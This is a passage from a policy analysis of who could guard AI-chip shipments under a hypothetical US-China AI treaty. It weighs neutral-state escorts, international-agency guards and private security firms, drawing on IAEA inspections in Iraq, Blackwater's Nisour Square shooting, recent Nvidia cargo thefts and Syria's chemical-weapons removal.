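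| Chip-supplying state, such as the Netherlands or South Korea | American allies | Heavy, on both | High, and its firms could lose sales under a treaty |

There are fewer traditionally neutral countries than in 1953. Sweden joined NATO in 2024. Switzerland has stayed out, but it adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Beijing might wonder whether it would do the same in a dispute over chips. A country in an alliance could still supply escorts if the other side consents. Denmark and Norway, both in NATO, sent ships to remove Syria's chemical weapons in an operation that Russia supported.

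*Large non-aligned states* can resist pressure better because they have big armies and economies. India's record in Korea would make it the natural choice if its relations with China were better. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their disputed border in 2020, and India is trying to build its own AI industry. Brazil has fewer quarrels with either power and is probably the stronger candidate, although it could not be a neutral escort for shipments inside Brazil.

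*Transit hubs* have ports that already handle chips and customs officers who can spot a false cargo declaration, as Malaysia's officers have shown. But the hubs also earn money from the trade that the treaty would restrict, and the Emirates are buying large numbers of advanced chips for their own data centres. Soldiers from a country that is short of chips would be an unwise choice to guard another country's shipments.

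*Chip-supplying states* would be the best at spotting fakes but the least likely to be accepted as escorts. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would be very unlikely to accept Taiwanese soldiers as neutral. China would see Dutch or South Korean guards as an extension of the American side. These countries could help more by lending testing equipment, or technicians who work under someone else's command.

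A less obvious candidate is a small country with peacekeeping experience and little AI industry. Uruguay, for example, already has peacekeepers in Sinai and trades heavily with China. But either great power could badly hurt its economy. Since no type of country meets every requirement, the parties might agree in advance on a pool of five or six countries and choose each escort from those with no interest in that route. Either great power could remove a country from the pool, but not while that country's soldiers were escorting a shipment.

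### Bribes, threats and retreat

A load of 200 H100s was worth more than $6 million at 2025 prices. A gang could offer a dozen guards $100,000 each and still make a large profit. A soldier from a poorer country would find that sum especially tempting. To reduce this risk, the parties could pay the guards well from a common fund, assign them to a journey at short notice, and leave the keys with somebody else. American and Chinese observers could ride along and check their own seals, as they would with a police escort.

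Pressure on the guards' government is harder to prevent. Instead of bribing a soldier, a great power could threaten his country with tariffs or offer it chips that the country's companies wanted. It might then ask the government to order a stop at a certain town or to keep quiet about a broken seal. Independent reports from the observers would make such a favour risky, because the escort's account could be checked against theirs.

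The Korean case suggests that a country under pressure from both sides may be able to resist it. The United States tried to persuade Sweden and Switzerland to leave the Supervisory Commission. Both thought the commission was inefficient and would have welcomed its end, but Jonsson writes that they refused because leaving on American terms would have harmed their relations with China and the Soviet Union. A country that trades about equally with both powers may therefore be a better choice than one that depends a little on one and not at all on the other.

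Escorts from almost any neutral country might retreat if attacked. A country with no stake in the chips has little reason to lose soldiers over them, and after the first deaths its parliament may demand that the rest come home. The treaty could require a contingent to finish its journey before withdrawing, and a second country to keep troops ready to replace it, but these requirements won't stop soldiers from fleeing an ambush. The parties could allow guards who have to abandon a shipment to destroy the chips first, provided that observers from both rivals confirm the destruction. Without that confirmation, a dishonest escort could sell the chips and report that it had destroyed them.

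## Could staff of an international agency guard the chips?

If an international agency guarded the chips, the parties would not have to find a country that both Washington and Beijing trust. The agency's staff would come from many states and formally take orders from none of them. One candidate is the Coalition Technical Body in the draft AI treaty, whose inspectors may accompany transfers. Arming those inspectors so that they could also guard the chips might seem like a small change.

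Having an international agency's staff guard the chips would be a large step, because inspecting material, owning it and commanding armed guards are very different roles. Governments have often agreed to agency inspections and occasionally to agency ownership, but there is hardly any precedent for a technical agency with its own armed force.

### What inspectors may do

The IAEA's founding treaty, its 1956 Statute, gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. They may also question anyone whose job involves it. Host officials can insist on accompanying inspectors but must not delay them. Staff have the immunities they need to work independently.

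IAEA inspectors have no police powers, so they have no right to break a lock, search a driver or stop a truck. An inspector who finds a locked door can demand that the host open it and can report a refusal to the agency's Director General, who informs the Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to correct a violation and must report it to the UN Security Council. If the state still fails to act, the Board may cut off assistance and ask for the return of material the agency supplied.

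The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules, set out in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Inspectors have the same protection from arrest as diplomats, and their immunity for official acts continues after they go home. They can contact headquarters in code and on their own approved equipment. But the host country may check their equipment at the border and turn away anything that does not match the approved list. Inspectors may not operate any part of a facility. The host must do everything in its power to keep them safe on the way to the site and back, so they depend on its police for protection.

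A state may also reject individual inspectors. It has 30 days to refuse a name on the agency's list, and any later objection takes effect after 30 days. Once the agency has notified the state of an inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone from that team. A similar rule would suit chip escorts. For example, China could refuse a former American soldier when the agency proposed him, but could not remove him the night before a shipment.

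### The clause on forcible seizure

The IAEA's Statute goes further by making the agency "responsible for storing and protecting materials in its possession". The agency must ensure that they are protected from bad weather, diversion, sabotage and "forcible seizure". When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he hoped it would draw nuclear material out of military stockpiles. Article IX therefore lets members offer material to the agency and keep it in their own stores or, if the agency agrees, in the agency's depots.

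The drafters evidently expected the agency to need guards, since Article VII includes them in its definition of staff. They also required the agency to spread out its stores so that no country or region held a large amount of weapons-usable and other "special fissionable" material.

The clause covers only what the agency possesses, and the agency could satisfy it by arranging for the host state's police to guard the depot. It does not authorise foreign guards to carry guns in the host state. The Statute also requires the agency to respect states' sovereign rights and, in Article VII, to keep its permanent staff to a minimum.

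Governments never handed over the large stocks that Eisenhower had in mind, and the IAEA does not appear to have raised an armed force under Article IX. Most nuclear material stayed with its owners, and inspectors checked it there. Negotiators could easily copy the clause into a chip treaty, but it would do little unless they also agreed on whose guards would carry it out.

### The trucks at Falluja

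In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare any material and equipment it could use to make nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to remove or destroy them. IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) reports that Iraq first replied that it had nothing to declare, then admitted to some nuclear material and facilities, and that a first inspection team spent nine days in the country in May.

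Thorne (1992), writing as a former member of the agency's team, reports in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs as soon as the first inspectors had left. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by using a magnetic field to separate its lighter and heavier atoms.

The second team had 18 members from eight countries, according to the UN Security Council's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1991). On 23 June Iraqi soldiers kept them out of a military site at Abu Ghraib, where the equipment was stored. The soldiers refused them entry again on 25 June and let them in on 26 June, after the equipment had gone. The American delegate complained in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) that the inspectors had once had to step aside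 to let heavy moving equipment into the site. Iraq later blamed the short notice and a religious holiday.

On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp in Falluja. While soldiers argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it, taking a long detour through village markets to reach the motorway. Thorne writes that they found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the load was uncovered, and several trucks had stalled.

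The acting chief inspector had asked the Iraqis not to move anything. The inspectors took many photographs. In *US to send special mission to Baghdad to discuss the latest clash* (1991), Rolf Ekéus, who headed UNSCOM, the UN commission working with the IAEA, said that soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras, although the inspectors' vehicle was white and had UN markings. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* describes the gunfire as warning shots to keep the inspectors away from the Iraqi vehicles. The trucks drove off with their cargo.

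### What the photographs achieved

The UN Security Council condemned Iraq the same day. Its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1991) warned of serious consequences if Iraq obstructed the inspectors again, and announced that a high-level mission would leave New York that evening. The mission's members were Ekéus, IAEA Director General Hans Blix, and UN Under-Secretary-General Yasushi Akashi.

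The mission obtained promises but no equipment. Pérez de Cuéllar (1991) passed its findings to the Council in *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991, adressée au Président du Conseil*. Iraqi ministers had promised free access and a right to stop and inspect moving vehicles. But the head of Iraq's atomic energy commission flatly denied that Iraq had ever had an enrichment programme, and the items Iraq displayed at Falluja were not the ones that had been on the trucks.

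On 7 July, nine days after the chase, Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme. Thorne reports that Iraq also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never told the agency about. Iraqi soldiers had buried most of the equipment in the desert and tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick. Inspectors tracked down the parts and, in October and November, supervised the start of their destruction.

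The unarmed witnesses had not stopped any of the trucks, but within months they had the cargo, partly because of the photographs. It also helped that Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions that the Council could tighten, and that foreign intelligence had told the inspectors where to look. According to The Washington Institute, an American research centre, the Council reacted more and more timidly to Iraqi obstruction once its members were no longer united.

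The United States and China would both be harder to pressure than Iraq was. Losing AI chips for nine days would also be worse than losing calutron magnets for that long, because a magnet is hard to move and useless on its own, whereas thieves could split up a load of chips and drive it away in ordinary cars. If a data centre was ready for them, about 1,300 H100s could reach the draft's banned threshold in nine days at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume.

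Rifles would probably not have helped the inspectors at Falluja. Two inspectors in a car would have had to open fire on an army convoy near its own camp, and they might well have been killed and the photographs lost.

Three months later, a different team of inspectors found bomb-design documents in central Baghdad, and Iraqi officials refused to let them leave the car park unless they gave the papers back. The inspectors stayed there for days while television crews broadcast the standoff around the world, and they left with a progress report on the design of a nuclear weapon. Unarmed staff can sometimes keep physical possession of material if the host is unwilling to use violence on camera. Chip inspectors could try the same thing by staying with a blocked truck, although a government that badly wanted the chips could carry them away.

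### Who guards the IAEA's own uranium?

Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, for countries that cannot buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The store can hold 90 tonnes in up to 60 steel cylinders. The IAEA owns the uranium but describes the store's safety and security as Kazakhstan's national responsibility.

The host agreement, in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), gives the agency strong legal protection. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium, and its courts cannot order anyone to seize it. Outsiders need the Director General's consent to enter the store, except for safety regulators, the plant's operator and people dealing with an emergency. The operator must record and report each visit made under these exceptions.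 The agency may add its own locks and seals.

The uranium had to cross other countries to get there, so the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 and later one with China. In *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved*, a newsletter article from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, the agency's head at the time said that Russia would ensure the security of the transport on its territory. China took on the same duty for its territory, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The agency made separate contracts with a Kazakh and a Russian transport company, according to The Times of Central Asia.

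| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Owning the uranium | IAEA |
| Guarding the store | Kazakhstan |
| Running the store | Ulba Metallurgical Plant |
| Securing transit | Russia and China, each on its own territory |
| Carrying the uranium | KTZ Express (Kazakhstan) and TENEX (Russia) |
| Paying for shipments | IAEA |
| Paying for storage | Kazakhstan, apart from one euro a year from the IAEA |

Even when the IAEA owned the cargo, it left the guarding to the states along the route, so it did not have to ask Russia or China to admit armed foreign guards.

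A chip treaty could copy this arrangement for the chips of a state that is withdrawing. Suppose Paraguay transfers ownership to the Technical Body when the trucks are loaded, and every country on the route has promised not to seize the Body's property. A Brazilian judge could then not hold the load on the grounds that a Paraguayan company still claimed the chips. If Brazilian police took them anyway, Brazil would be breaking its own agreement with the Body and could not call it a commercial dispute. It would be harder to get agreement on transferring ownership for domestic shipments, since the draft lets companies keep title to chips in shared facilities.

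The fuel bank is an easy case, though. Nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further, and a full cylinder weighs more than two tonnes. Kazakhstan volunteered to host the bank and has little reason to steal fuel it could buy. The bank also took almost nine years to open after the IAEA's Board approved it in December 2010. Kazakhstan wanted a list of imports 90 days ahead and transport details 30 days ahead. A chip treaty would need standard transit agreements in place before it took effect.

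### Armed staff in United Nations service

The first IAEA team in Iraq had some armed guards, whom the UN sent from New York to protect the inspectors in case law and order had broken down. The UN also stationed a few hundred lightly armed guards in northern Iraq from 1991, with the government's consent, to protect its relief operation. Guards like these can deter looters and keep a crowd away from a truck, but their pistols would be little use against an army.

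Heavier weapons would not guarantee that the guards could protect the chips either. In May 2000 rebels in Sierra Leone captured about 500 UN peacekeepers. The peacekeepers were soldiers, authorised by the Security Council to use force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. But they were spread across the country in small groups, which the rebels could surround before help arrived.

A chip convoy would be in a similar position, because it is a small group on a long road. Unless the agency had its own helicopters and reserve troops, it would have to rely on the host country's police or army for rescue. Captured guards would also give the attackers something to bargain with besides the chips.

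### Who would command the guards?

Under the draft AI treaty, the agency's guards would ultimately answer to the Executive Council. Either the United States or China could block any Council order, such as one to send guards to its own territory.

That would reassure the two governments, and it is probably the only arrangement they would accept. It would also make the guards least useful against the two states best able to build a secret AI project. If Chinese troops surrounded a convoy, China's representative could stop the Council from ordering the guards to resist. The Council could reduce this problem by approving standing orders before the first shipment, so that guards under attack would not have to wait for a vote.

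Other countries might not see such a force as international. A Brazilian politician could reasonably object that the guards worked for an international agency in name but took orders from the US and China. Adding other powerful states to the Council, as Scher and colleagues allow, would make the force look fairer, but each new member could also block it.

The IAEA's Board avoids deadlock because it decides most questions by simple majority and no member has a veto. It therefore needed only a majority to find, in July 1991, that Iraq had broken its inspection agreement. Great powers accept this rule for inspections because the Board can embarrass them but cannot send troops. They would be much less willing to let a majority of other governments command armed guards on their roads.

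*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Governments would regulate their own AI companies, and the agency would check that their rules met a common standard. A companion agreement would stop countries without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Belfield's steps towards that agreement include a register of chips, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits.

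The threat of losing imports could protect shipments without guards. A transit country that stole 500 chips might never be able to buy the next generation. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Cutting off chips should therefore be easier than cutting off nuclear equipment. A cutoff would be a serious threat to Brazil or Malaysia. It would do little to deter the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and it would deter China less each year as China's own chip industry grows.

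### Loyalties and secrets

The agency would also have to decide whom to hire. When Iraq complained in 1991 about the make-up of some inspection teams, the UN's mission replied that expertise in nuclear weapons was essentially limited to the five recognised nuclear powers. People who can tell a working H100 from a convincing fake are less rare, but many of the best ones work in the United States, China or Taiwan. Relying on people of those nationalities would make the agency more skilled but weaken its claim to be neutral.

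Guards are easier to find than chip experts, since former police officers and soldiers live everywhere. But they would speak different languages and have different training on when to shoot, so they would need months of practice together. Inspections in Iraq suggest that experience working together matters. The IAEA formed a planning team on 15 April 1991 and had 35 people on a plane to Baghdad a month later, which Thorne credits partly to its inspectors having worked together before. The UN's missile and chemical teams had no such experience and took longer to prepare.

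The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Such rules are hard to enforce. A Chinese guard on a two-year contract may expect to go back to a Chinese police force, and an American may hope for a job in Washington, so either might do his own government a favour. Permanent contracts and agency pensions would weaken that incentive but make the force expensive.

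International agencies have trouble both obtaining secrets and keeping them. In Iraq, inspectors needed governments' intelligence to find anything hidden, because the agency's routine inspections had covered little more than a quarter of the main nuclear site, but governments passed on edited versions of what they knew. A chip agency would need intelligence about planned robberies, and Washington would hesitate to share it with a team that included Chinese nationals.

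Agency guards could also leak information, as mixed crews could. Scher and colleagues accept that verification under their treaty could expose sensitive information. The IAEA prohibits staff from revealing confidential information, and a chip agency should do the same, but it would be safer to tell guards less. For example, the agency could tell them the route only an hour before departure, so that they have little information to sell.

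### The price of a standing force

Some rough figures show why an agency might prefer observers. Suppose that 20 convoys are on the road on an average day, each with 12 agency guards. To allow for leave, training and rest, the agency employs three people for every one on the road. If each costs $200,000 a year in pay, travel and equipment, then

annual cost = 20 × 12 × 3 × $200,000 = $144 million.

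At 2025 prices that would buy about 4,800 H100s. Two unarmed observers per convoy would cost $24 million on the same assumptions. The true figures could be much higher or lower, but 12 guards will always cost several times as much as two observers, and they would also need armouries and armoured vehicles. The host would probably send its own police in either case, which means much of the extra money would pay for a second set of guards.

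An agency would also need many guards during the first months of consolidation and far fewer afterwards, when most shipments would carry new chips from a few factories. It would either pay hundreds of people to wait for the next withdrawal crisis or dismiss them and have no trained guards when it came. Borrowing soldiers from member states when it needed more guards would be cheaper, but their governments could call them home.

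## Could private security companies do the job?

A private company would avoid the agency's staffing problem, because it can hire 300 guards for a busy year and move them to other contracts afterwards. Companies also know this cargo, since AI hardware often travels with commercial trucking firms, sometimes with a private guard following in a car. Many loads get less protection, and computer and networking equipment worth several million dollars frequently moves as ordinary dry freight, according to *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026), an analysis by Verisk, an American firm that collects theft data for insurers.

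### Two trucks that drove on

In August 2026, Wired reporters Paresh Dave and Aarian Marshall described two thefts in California in which private escorts failed to protect trucks carrying technology from Silicon Valley to Southern California. Private guards followed each truck in an unmarked car. Hours into one journey, another driver rear-ended the escort car and fled. In the other case, a car nudged the escort into a spin. Both trucks kept going and never arrived. The reporters' source was Gerardo Pachuca, a freight security consultant and former Los Angeles sheriff's detective, who said he had learned of the cases from law enforcement. Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes their account.

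TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) reports that Wired could not independently verify the incidents, because Pachuca cited open investigations and withheld identifying details. Two other people in the industry had heard about such attacks. J.J. Coughlin, who chairs a transport security council, said an escort company had reported one. Danny Ramon of Overhaul, a freight-monitoring company, had heard about the rear-end collision from law enforcement sources. Overhaul had issued an alert in June about what appears to be the same theft. Today's Trucking's *Security firm warns of new tactic targeting escort-protected shipments* reported that investigators had not yet confirmed a connection between the crash and the theft. Overhaul also sells tracking services, so it has a commercial reason to alarm shippers.

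Pachuca, Coughlin and Ramon all think the truck drivers may have been involved. An honest driver who lost his escort would probably have stopped or telephoned. In the case Overhaul described, the guards repeatedly tried and failed to reach the truck, and nobody could find the driver afterwards. This doesn't prove he was involved, since robbers could have threatened or kidnapped him. But if he was, the guards were protecting the load from outsiders while a thief drove the truck.

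A larger theft began in Oakland on 29 August, and the published accounts of it mention no escort. A truck with a food company's logo collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. It made several hours-long stops before investigators lost track of it in Southern California (Brink, 2026, *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*). The victim went to the police on 13 September, 15 days after the pickup. The reported value of $11.4 million would buy about 380 H100s at 2025 prices, a load of the size a treaty would often send by road. The police have confirmed neither the value nor the contents, and they have not established whether the driver was an impostor. They had made no arrests by early November (ABC News, 2026, *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist*).

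Some thieves have good information. David Warrick, an executive at Overhaul, said that crime syndicates had penetrated the supply chain down to drivers and warehouse operators (Rogelberg, 2026, *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy*). Other thieves are guessing, such as those who stole two trailers containing 40,000 pounds of sand from a Fremont warehouse in September. One of the trailers had Nvidia's logo on its side.

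### How large is the problem?

Verisk estimates that cargo thieves in the United States and Canada stole nearly $725 million in goods in 2025, in 3,594 incidents. In the second quarter of 2026, incidents fell 26% from a year earlier to 677, but losses more than doubled to $304.6 million. The average documented loss in the first nine months of the year was $448,456, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). A load of 200 H100s would be worth about 13 times as much.

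AI equipment is a small part of the total so far. Overhaul has counted more than $150 million in losses since it began keeping track (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). Even if all of that had been chips, it would equal roughly 5,000 H100s, while the research institute Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A treaty would make legal chips scarcer and stolen ones more valuable, so theft could grow.

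Theft methods matter more than the totals when choosing an escort. Verisk classed 158 of that quarter's 677 incidents, about 23%, as fictitious pickups, in which an impostor collects the load. Guards following the truck would not prevent such a theft, because the driver is the thief. Checking the driver's identity at the loading dock would do more good than a second car and cost far less.

### What may a private guard do?

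Private guards have about the same right of self-defence as any other citizen. In many countries they may also hold someone they catch committing a serious crime until the police arrive, but they usually may not search passing cars or close roads.

A private guard needs a licence for his gun, which may be valid only in the place that issued it. The United States had this problem with armoured cars, whose crews often cross state lines. In 1993 Congress passed a law that lets a crew licensed in its home state carry weapons in other states. No comparable arrangement covers national borders, so a company escorting chips from Paraguay to Brazil would need two sets of permits or two teams.

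Governments have agreed on some standards for private security companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks that produced the Montreux Document in September 2008. It distinguishes between the contracting state, which hires a company; the territorial state, where the company works; and the home state, where it is registered. The first part restates each state's existing legal duties. The second lists more than 70 good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it and requiring training on the use of force.

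China and the United States were among the 17 states that first endorsed the Montreux Document, so negotiators could borrow from it without much argument. It would help a ministry write a good contract. But it creates no new legal duties and has no enforcement body, so it would not help the family of someone a guard had shot. It also addresses armed conflict, although it states that its practices could be useful elsewhere.

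In 2010, 58 private security companies signed the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The code allows guards to use firearms against people on much the same grounds as the United Nations standard for police, so it does not permit shooting someone to save a crate of chips. An association in Geneva certifies and monitors member companies and can expel them. Expulsion would hurt a company that depends on government contracts, but the association cannot use that threat against companies that never joined.

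Under guidelines adopted in 2012, United Nations offices may hire an armed security company only if adequate protection is not available from the host government, another member state or the UN's own security staff. The company must belong to the association for the industry's code of conduct and have at least five years' experience, and a senior UN official must approve the contract. A chip treaty could adopt the same order of preference, with private companies last.

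### Nisour Square

The worst known shooting by private guards happened on 16 September 2007 in Baghdad. Blackwater, an American company, was protecting diplomats under a contract with the US State Department. After a car bomb exploded near an American official's meeting, a Blackwater team in four armoured vehicles drove to Nisour Square, a busy traffic circle, and stopped traffic to clear a route.

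Ahmed Haithem Ahmed Al Rubia'y, a medical student, was driving a white Kia near the front of the line, with his mother in the car. A guard shot him dead, the car rolled forward, and several guards fired machine guns and grenade launchers at the Kia and then at people trying to get away. They killed 17 Iraqis, by the Iraqi government's count. The guards said they had taken the Kia for a car bomb and had come under fire. Witnesses in the square said nobody had shot at the guards.

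Iraq could not try them. In 2004 the American-led occupation authority had issued an order that made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi courts for acts under their contracts, and the order was still in force. Any trial had to take place in the United States, where it went slowly:

- In December 2008 prosecutors charged five guards over 14 of the deaths, and a sixth pleaded guilty.
- A judge dismissed the case a year later because prosecutors had relied on statements that the State Department had compelled the guards to make. An appeals court revived it in 2011, and prosecutors later dropped the charges against one man.
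- In October 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter. Slatten received a life sentence and the others 30 years each.
- In 2017 an appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten and shorter sentences for the other three. Slatten's second trial ended without a verdict. A third jury convicted him in December 2018, and he again received a life sentence.
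- On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four men.

The guards also argued that American courts had no power over them. The prosecutors used a law that covered civilian contractors who supported the Defense Department's mission, and Blackwater worked for the State Department. The appeals court did not reject this argument until 2017, ten years after the shooting. Before the first convoy left, a chip treaty that used private guards would have to name the courts that could try them.

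Pardons would be harder to guard against. If an American company's employee killed a bystander in Brazil, and Brazil had agreed to leave the trial to American courts, a later US president could pardon the killer for domestic reasons. A careful host country would therefore refuse to give private guards immunity, which would leave them at risk of prosecution in its courts.

### The *Seaman Guard Ohio*

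On 12 October 2013 the Indian coast guard stopped the *Seaman Guard Ohio* off Tamil Nadu, at the southern tip of India, and took it into the port of Tuticorin. The ship belonged to AdvanFort, an American security company, and flew the flag of Sierra Leone. It was a floating base for guards who protected merchant ships from pirates. It carried 35 people, from Britain, Estonia, India and Ukraine, along with 35 assault rifles and more than 5,000 rounds of ammunition.

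The police arrested everyone for carrying arms in Indian waters without permission. The men replied that the weapons were for lawful work at sea and that the ship had come close to land because it needed fuel and the weather was bad. The Madras High Court threw out the arms charges in July 2014. A year later India's Supreme Court restored them and ordered a trial. In January 2016 a court in Tuticorin convicted all 35 and sentenced each to five years in prison. The High Court acquitted them in November 2017, accepting that the ship had entered Indian waters out of necessity.

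The guards had been unable to go home for about four years, part of which they spent in prison, although nobody had accused them of shooting anyone. The Italian marines of the *Enrica Lexie* eventually received immunity as state officials. These guards worked for a private company, so they could not claim that immunity, and the company could only provide them with lawyers.

A chip shipment with private armed guards would run this risk at every unplanned stop, unless planners had obtained permits for the fallback ports. On routes without pirates, keeping the guns off the ship would be simpler.

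### The case for hiring a company

The strongest evidence in favour of private armed guards comes from piracy off Somalia. Shipping companies began hiring them in large numbers around 2011, and in 2012 Andrew Shapiro, a US assistant secretary of state, said that pirates had never captured a ship with armed guards aboard. Naval patrols also helped, but most crews evidently found the guards worth paying for. However, pirates can look for an easier target, while a gang that knows what is in a particular truck has a reason to plan how to get past its guards.

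Companies can also move quickly. A trucking firm can send a vehicle the next day, and the draft AI treaty's 120-day deadline for consolidation would be hard to meet without commercial trucks. A local firm would also look ordinary and give politicians little to object to. In Brazil, for example, a Brazilian company's guards would wear no foreign uniform and would already have Brazilian permits.

Insurance is a less obvious advantage of using private companies. An insurer that may have to pay for a $6 million load will ask about the locks, the drivers and the tracker, and will charge more if the answers are poor. Wells (2026), in *Finding the Best Defense to Protect Against Cargo Theft*, reports that some American insurers have responded to the recent thefts by raising rates and deductibles. But compensating the owner doesn't help the treaty's members find the stolen chips or stop a data centre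 from running them.

### Who controls the company?

The public would probably trust private guards least of the five kinds of escort. If a shipment disappeared, people would suspect that somebody had bribed the guards, and the company would have commercial reasons to say little. Governments could not escape the blame by hiring a company either, because under international law a state that gives a company official powers is generally responsible for how the company uses them.

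Bribery is a risk with every type of escort, but low pay and high turnover make it worse in private security. Subcontracting adds people whom nobody has vetted. In 2010 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives investigated a $2.16 billion contract for trucking supplies to American bases in Afghanistan. The trucking companies had to arrange their own protection, and much of it came from local warlords. The investigators concluded that the contract had fuelled extortion and that some of the protection money had probably reached the Taliban. A treaty could ban subcontracting, but a firm without enough guards for its convoys would be tempted to do it anyway.

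A company's home government can also give it orders. In China, a 2010 regulation requires the state to own at least 51% of any company that provides armed escorts, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Washington would treat such a company as part of the Chinese government. American firms are more independent, but under the Defense Production Act of 1950 the president can make companies put government contracts first, and a firm that depends on Pentagon contracts would be reluctant to refuse a discreet government request. A company from a third country would help, although it would face the same pressure as that country's soldiers.

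### Would bonds and vetting be enough?

One remedy is to make the company deposit money that it loses if the chips go missing. Suppose a dishonest firm could sell a load for V dollars, and has a probability p of getting caught. If it is caught, it loses both the chips and a bond of B dollars. Theft then does not pay, on average, when

B > V × (1 − p) ÷ p.

Olaf Groth, a Berkeley professor, told ABC News that Nvidia chips sell for about twice as much abroad, which would make V about $12 million for a load of 200 H100s. If investigators catch half of thefts, the bond has to exceed $12 million. The minimum falls to $3 million if they catch 80%, and rises to $48 million if they catch 20%, which few trucking firms could afford for a single load. Better tracking reduces the bond required. But a driver who steals for himself doesn't lose the bond, and a bond of this size wouldn't deter a government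 that wanted the chips.

Vetting by both parties would address a different weakness. The United States and China could each strike companies off a list and reject individual guards. This would exclude people with criminal records and firms with obvious ties to one side. It would miss a driver who was honest when vetted but later started gambling. It would also fail if an impostor arrived under a vetted company's name, unless somebody at the dock checked his face and truck against the approved records.

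A police officer on the journey would have the power to arrest, which private guards lack. The officer should sit in the cab of the truck, because in the California cases the guards were in another vehicle and a single collision separated them from the load. A dishonest driver would also find it much harder to leave the route with an officer beside him. The two could still plan a theft together, so an observer in a second car would remain useful, and a crash involving that car should count as an alarm.

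Once police are riding in the truck, though, the company's guns add little. The simplest remedy is to limit the company to driving, lifting and storing. Commercial firms filled this role for the IAEA's uranium, as merchant ships did for Syria's chemical weapons. This would keep most of the speed and capacity that make companies attractive, and no company employee would have to decide whether to shoot. Private armed guards would be used only where the law allows them and no reliable public force is available.

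### Checking instead of guarding

Companies might be more useful as inspectors than as escorts. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) discuss how the United States could check whether exported chips have stayed where they are supposed to be. They suggest that accredited private auditors share the work because the American export-control agency is short of money and staff, though no accreditation system exists yet. They think the methods they discuss could also help monitor a future international agreement.

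An auditor would first take a random sample of chips and trace each one through the bills of lading, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. At the destination, the auditor would compare serial numbers with the register and test whether the machines work. For a treaty shipment, one firm could audit the loading and a competing firm could audit the arrival.

Auditing suits private firms because it requires little power over anyone. An auditor needs the right to enter and read records, but not a gun or the authority to arrest people. An auditor's mistakes are also easier to correct than a guard's failure to stop a robbery, because the parties can send a second auditor to count the same chips if they doubt the first report.

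Auditors can still be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and make sure the equipment runs. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it.

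That test doesn't work in transit, and neither does a location check that times a chip's replies to trusted servers. Auditors would therefore have to work at both ends of the journey while someone else watched the truck. The auditors would also need to be independent of the companies they check. If the owner of the chips chooses and pays the auditor, a strict auditor may lose the next contract. The treaty's common fund could pay instead, and the Technical Body could assign auditors at random.

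## How were the guards divided when Syria's chemical weapons were removed?

When Syria gave up its chemical weapons in 2014, about 1,300 tons of chemicals had to cross the country during a civil war. The operation used almost every kind of escort. Syrian soldiers guarded the truck convoys, while staff from two international organisations checked the cargo at both ends of the road. Danish and Norwegian merchant ships then carried it across the Mediterranean, accompanied by warships from rival powers.

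### Consent, a decision and a resolution

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area outside Damascus where opponents of President Bashar al-Assad held many neighbourhoods. Mauroni (2017), in *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons*, a US Air Force study, blames the Syrian military and gives an estimate of more than 1,400 dead. President Obama threatened air strikes but called them off after Syria admitted having chemical weapons and agreed to give them up. On 14 September, the United States and Russia, Assad's ally, agreed on a framework for eliminating the weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

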